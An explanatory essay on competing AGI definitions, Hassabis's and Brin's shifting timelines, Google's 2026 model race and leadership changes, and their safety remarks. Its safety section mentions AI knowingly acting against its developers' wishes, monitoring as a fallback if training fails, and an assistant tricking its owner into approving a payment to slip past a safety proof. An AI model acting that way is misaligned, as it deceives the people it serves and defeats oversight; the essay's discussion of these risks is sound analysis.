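Hassabis warned about errors building up in a world model. If a system predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets through a 100-step plan without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time.

Hassabis told Kantrowitz at Davos that a video model that can generate 10 or 20 seconds of a realistic scene is a kind of model of the physical world, though not a completely accurate one. He said AI systems still could not plan over very long periods, as people do when they study for four years to get a better job. Google has since called its world model Genie 4 a "key stepping stone" to AGI. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* argues that creating convincing fake worlds does not mean AI understands the real one. Robots test that understanding more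 strictly than video does, because a robot that misjudges the weight of a pan will drop it.

At I/O, Hassabis argued that an AGI must understand its physical surroundings, and this part of his definition supports Google's product strategy. He said Google had therefore built Gemini to be multimodal from the beginning, so that it could handle images and sound as well as text. This made the early work harder, but the same abilities can serve both an assistant that accompanies its user and a robot that has to find its way around. He wanted to see Project Astra's software on a robot. Glasses show the assistant what the user sees and leave the user's hands free, which a phone cannot do for someone who is cooking.

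The definition also suits Google commercially. Hassabis said at Davos that Anthropic makes no image, multimodal or world models, so a standard based only on language and code would favour a competitor. Google's interest in the standard is worth noting, but it does not make the standard wrong, since people also use their intelligence to act in the physical world.

In January 2026 the glasses were still in development with Samsung and the eyewear companies Warby Parker and Gentle Monster. Hassabis was working on them personally and hoped people would start to see them "maybe by the summer". He thought the problems of earlier devices, bulky frames and short battery life, were more or less solved. He was less satisfied with robots, whose bodily control he called "way off" that of elite athletes. He now included such physical intelligence in AGI, which was a higher bar than the understanding of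 surroundings he had asked for at I/O.

Brin made a similar argument in June 2026 at AGI House, a gathering place for AI entrepreneurs in California. According to *谢尔盖·布林现身"开放麦* (Yara, 2026), he said that an AI able to do anything a person can do must be able to interact with the physical world and imagine how its actions would change it. He was describing what AGI would need under one of two definitions, a condition omitted from the headline of *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language* (Liang, 2026). Liang's newspaper, Digitimes, had reported in February that Google was bringing Intrinsic, Alphabet's robotics software company, in-house to speed up its work on physical AI.

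### Competing definitions

Brin told the same audience that he tends to think of AGI as AI that can improve itself, though he allowed that the other definition might be more correct. A system might meet his definition but not the other if, for example, it could rewrite its own training methods but couldn't load a dishwasher.

On Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025, Legg divided the term differently, into "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, and "full AGI", one that covers everything human cognition can achieve. Minimal AGI is close to what Hassabis calls typical human intelligence, and full AGI is close to what he calls AGI. Legg and Hassabis, who cofounded DeepMind, could therefore disagree about whether to call a system AGI even if they agreed about its abilities.

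OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. He told journalists, "I think we're there," but left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He has also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also said AGI was already here, 程 reports, but added that thousands of agents had no chance of building a company like Nvidia.

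Constantin gives OpenAI's definition as systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI's charter of 2018 is more specific and asks for highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The choice of definition largely decides whether Brockman was right:

| Definition | Do the systems of late 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|
| Generally smarter than humans (OpenAI, in Constantin) | Arguably, depending on which abilities count |
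| Better than people at most valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | Probably not: Astra matched professionals on about 21% of freelance projects |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Not in Legg's view: he was still forecasting its arrival in November |
| AI that improves itself (Brin) | Partly: AI does much of the work, but people direct it |
| Anything a person can do (Brin's alternative) | No, because of physical tasks |
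| All that the brain's architecture has achieved (Hassabis) | No, because of invention, consistency and physical tasks |

The freelance score comes from a table published by Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, and such projects are only one part of the economy, but the score is still hard to reconcile with the word "most" in the charter. According to Constantin, Legg told the Financial Times that month that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. Siegler thought Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term. Hassabis had objected to using the term that way in January, when Kantrowitz told him that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wished everyone could agree that the industry had already "whooshed by" AGI.

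## The 2030 forecasts, the race and the safety answers

Kantrowitz asked whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Brin said before, and Hassabis said "just after". Earlier in the talk, while discussing emotion, Hassabis had put AGI "on a five to 10 year time scale", which from May 2025 means 2030 to 2035. His later answer is at the early end of that range, so AGI arriving in 2034 would fit his first forecast but not his second.

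### How far apart the two men were

Neither man gave a probability, so their answers show only whether each thought AGI more likely to arrive before or after 2030. If Brin had put the chance of AGI before 2030 at 55% and Hassabis had put it at 45%, they would have given opposite answers despite nearly agreeing. Assuming AGI had the same chance of arriving each year until it did, the probability that it had arrived would reach 50% in May 2029 on Brin's estimate and in September 2030 on Hassabis's, only 16 months later. The gap could also have been much larger, because Brin's "before" allows for a date as early as 2026.

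Brin and Hassabis may not have been predicting the same thing, since Brin tends to think of AGI as AI that improves itself and Hassabis sets a much broader standard. So they could give different dates even if they expected the same progress. Axios reported from the event that predictions across the industry ranged from two years to ten, which puts both answers near the middle.

### Hassabis's later dates

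Hassabis has given many forecasts, usually as a distance in years. Converting them to calendar years shows when he actually changed his mind.

| When he spoke | What he said | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years (as reported) | 2028–2030 |
| May 2025 | Five to ten years, then "just after" 2030 | 2030–2035 |
| January 2026 | Still on "the same kind of timeline" | 50% by the end of the decade |
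| January 2026, same conversation | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 |

The first row comes from an earlier interview with Kantrowitz. Both January 2026 statements come from a conversation at Davos with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which the World Economic Forum published. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, reminded Hassabis that he had given a 50% chance by the end of the decade, and he stood by that estimate. Later he spoke of "my timelines of like five to 10 years away". The two statements are hard to reconcile, since the second range starts just as the decade ends. He had used the same phrase at I/O eight months earlier, so repeating it made his forecast eight months later, probably unintentionally.

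In May 2026 he told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as a possibility. Most of the change since I/O 2025 was the passing of a year. At Stanford, in the same week as I/O 2026, he forecast 2030 "plus or minus a year". McDowell (2026) published that conversation on 18 June, with an automated transcript that has "20, 30" where he evidently said 2030. The Paper's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026), a Chinese news report that also supplies the April forecast, reported the Stanford figure as three to five years.

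Hassabis's forecast really did change in October. His new range of two to three years ran to October 2029 at the latest, so he had moved to Brin's answer and roughly back to where he reportedly stood in January 2025. The range comes from Kanchwala's summary of a Wall Street Journal profile. The words she quotes from Hassabis, "It's soon" and "I'm updating nearer and nearer", support the shift to an earlier date better than they support the exact years.

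### What other forecasters expected

Brin does not seem to have given a new date for AGI. At AGI House in June 2026, according to Yara, a questioner told him that many people expected AGI within a year or two and asked about Google in three years. Brin talked about using AI tools to build better AI tools. He guessed that something close to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could become AGI, though he said the design had already changed a lot since the original paper.

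In November 2026, Shane Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He called the figure provisional. Minimal AGI is a lower standard than Hassabis's, so it could arrive before 2028 while the AGI Hassabis describes is still years away.

A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May 2026 expected a much longer wait. The institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median dates of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction. Both dates assume that the milestone comes this century, so they don't reflect doubts about whether it will. The test is also strict, because falling short in a single occupation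 would delay the milestone. But the panel answered before AI solved several famous mathematical problems that autumn, and its members might give earlier dates now.

Brin and Hassabis knew things the panel did not, including how Google's unreleased models were performing. That knowledge is more useful for forecasting the next year or so than for forecasting five years ahead, especially if AGI depends on breakthroughs that nobody has made yet.

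They also had a commercial interest in sounding optimistic, since an early date for AGI makes Google's spending on data centres easier to justify and its laboratory more attractive to researchers. Hassabis told his Stanford audience that some of his peers were "way too certain" and that some of the industry's messaging might be about raising money. He also gave later dates than Amodei, who had predicted AI at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields by 2026 or 2027 and said at Davos that this prediction would not be far off. That counts against the idea that Hassabis's forecast was only a sales pitch.

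By 2026 he had a different reason to stress how close AGI was. He closed that year's I/O by saying that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity", a line he told Semafor his team had debated "back and forth". He told Axios that such terms were "a little bit provocative" and that he used them partly to make governments and economists prepare. There is little doubt that he is sincere, but wanting people to hurry gives him a reason to mention the early end of the range.

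### Google's attempt to be first

Brin said that "we fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI". He supposed one company or country would reach AGI first, but added that AGI is "kind of a spectrum", so several might reach it at roughly the same time. He also expected each success to inspire others, as he already saw in the "constant leapfrog" between AI companies. Hassabis also thought some organizations would reach AGI first, and said it was hard to see what would happen afterwards.

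Google's position since then has changed several times:

| Date | Google's leading model | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | Ahead of its rivals |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Behind five or six other companies |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | First |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Third |

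The last four rows rely on the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which combines several tests into one index. Its co-founder Micah Hill-Smith described the August position to Fortune in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Google showed Gemini 3.5 Pro at I/O in May and promised to release it the next month, but missed that target and another in mid-July. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on a failure to give coding enough priority. One said Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals moved ahead on coding and agents.

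Google also lost many senior researchers. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic. On 5 August Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, announced that he was leaving to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le joined him, and that Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a founding investor.

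The same day, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become Google DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Google described Hassabis's new job as an expanded role and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Three of its engineers told Fortune that power was moving from London to California. Google disputed that, but Cai (2026), in *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, reports that some non-technical teams did move from DeepMind into the parent organization.

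The change was less sudden than it looked. Cai's sources said that Hassabis had handed management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting it in 2023, and that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year. Hassabis wrote in a note to staff, which he and Pichai published, that Kavukcuoglu and Gemini's other leaders had been running it "for a while". So others may already have been doing much of the work when Brin joked at I/O 2025 that he could ask for AGI and Hassabis had to deliver it.

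Brin's influence grew over the same period, although he holds no executive title. Cai reports that Brin told hundreds of employees at a meeting in April 2026 that DeepMind had to move faster, and that he steered resources towards AI that improves itself without human help. One of Cai's sources said that Brin backed Kavukcuoglu. But Brin said at AGI House that outsiders exaggerated his part in Gemini's success. He described his job as prodding Kavukcuoglu's team about neglected ideas, sometimes disruptively, while Kavukcuoglu got things done.

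Gemini 4 made Google competitive again. The first version scored 23 points more than Google's previous model larger than its small Flash models (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Google first offered it to a small group of cybersecurity partners (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026). Four weeks later, its successor took first place on Artificial Analysis' index, though it still trailed Claude Opus 5.5 in coding (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). It kept the lead for three weeks at most, because by 18 November GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were ahead of Google's newest model (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

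Brin's phrase "constant leapfrog" describes this well. Google could still be first, as he intends, but nothing in the record makes it the favourite. The index also covers only finished models that companies have offered to outsiders, and a high score on it does not measure closeness to AGI.

Whether leapfrogging would continue after AGI depends mainly on how quickly it could improve itself. If the first AGI could improve itself much faster than rivals could copy it, a lead of a few weeks might grow until nobody could catch up. If chips, experiments or factories limited the pace, rivals would have time to catch up. At Davos, Hassabis thought a self-improvement loop could work in coding and mathematics, but he called a full loop without people "an unknown" and said that physical experiments and robot hardware might slow it down. Hill-Smith thought Google could do very well even without the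 best model, because it also owns the chips, the cloud service and the products.

### What they said about safety

Kantrowitz came closest to asking about danger when he asked about an intelligence explosion. Hassabis ruled out only an "uncontrolled" one and did not explain what would keep one under control. In his other main remark on safety, he said developers might use the first safe and reliable AGI systems to produce many others with "sort of provably" safe designs.

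A proof of safety would be valuable because people could check it without trusting the AI that wrote it. But someone first has to state exactly what the system must never do, and the proof covers only that. For example, a proof that an assistant never sends money without its owner's approval would not rule out the assistant tricking the owner into approving. The proof would also depend on assumptions about the computer and the people around it. Hassabis did not say which properties he had in mind. His plan would not help with the first AGI, which developers would have to make safe by other means.

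He also said there was "a bit of time, not much time, but some time" for research. He was discussing whether AI should imitate emotions, so the remark is weak evidence of his views on safety research in general.

Misuse came up only when Hassabis mentioned that watermarks help against deepfakes and misinformation, and nobody discussed job losses, partly because of the questions asked. At Davos, when Minton Beddoes asked about employment, Hassabis said AI might begin to affect entry-level jobs and internships that year. In the short term, he expected new and perhaps more meaningful jobs to make up for the losses.

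A month before the interview, DeepMind published a much more thorough treatment of safety, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). It divides the risks into four kinds: people misusing AI, AI knowingly acting against its developers' wishes, AI causing harm by mistake, and harm from interactions among many people and systems where no single one is at fault. It concentrates on the first two. To prevent misuse, it recommends securing the models and restricting access to dangerous abilities. For AI that acts against its developers' wishes, it proposes better training and oversight, then monitoring and access limits that should still work if the training fails. This plan is more cautious than the one Hassabis sketched on stage because it does not depend on getting the first system right.

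### Racing and caution

The obvious objection to Brin's goal is that a company trying to be first has less time to make its systems safe. Hassabis has made this argument himself, and at Stanford he called the competition between laboratories a prisoner's dilemma. In such a dilemma, two laboratories might each score 3 if both are careful and 1 if both rush, but if only one rushes, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Whatever the other does, each scores higher by rushing, so both rush and score 1 instead of 3. Hassabis said he would have preferred to build AGI in something like CERN, the international physics laboratory, even if it took perhaps ten years longer.

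Events at Google give the objection some force. Brin pushed for speed and for self-improving AI, which Hassabis told Axios carried risks, and Hassabis then gave up day-to-day control of the laboratory. One engineer told Fortune about working 60-hour weeks for a long time because of the race. These events show the kind of pressure the company was under, though they don't prove that it skipped any safety work.

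The usual reply is that someone will build AGI anyway, so it is better for a careful developer to lead. A leader can delay a release to test it and can influence what governments require, while a company that drops out loses the ability to do either. When Minton Beddoes suggested at Davos that Amodei could just slow down, he answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. He was confident that he and Hassabis could settle things between themselves if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China.

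This reply works only if the leader has time to spare and is willing to use it. In the autumn of 2026 a lead was about three weeks, which is not much time to investigate a dangerous flaw. Every laboratory can also consider itself the careful one. Google's claim to be careful was weakened in 2026, when it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees asked Pichai to reconsider, and Alex Turner, who helped write DeepMind's 2025 safety paper, resigned over the deal.

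Hassabis's answer to the dilemma is common rules for everyone. At Davos he called for international minimum safety standards for releasing AI and thought a slightly slower pace might be good, but would need coordination. In May he told Axios that safety work "needs to be accelerated" and that he was discussing measures with the heads of other leading laboratories. At Stanford he asked for "smart regulation" that could adapt quickly, probably with advice from the laboratories because they see new developments first. Their advice would keep the regulator better informed, but it would also give the companies a say in their own rules.

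In October he told the Wall Street Journal that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". Kanchwala found this hard to reconcile with a report that he had warned a summit in Dublin of a serious security incident within about two years unless governments and companies raised their standards. The two positions are compatible if the standards can change as the technology does. But by then he expected AGI in two to three years, which leaves little time to agree on them.
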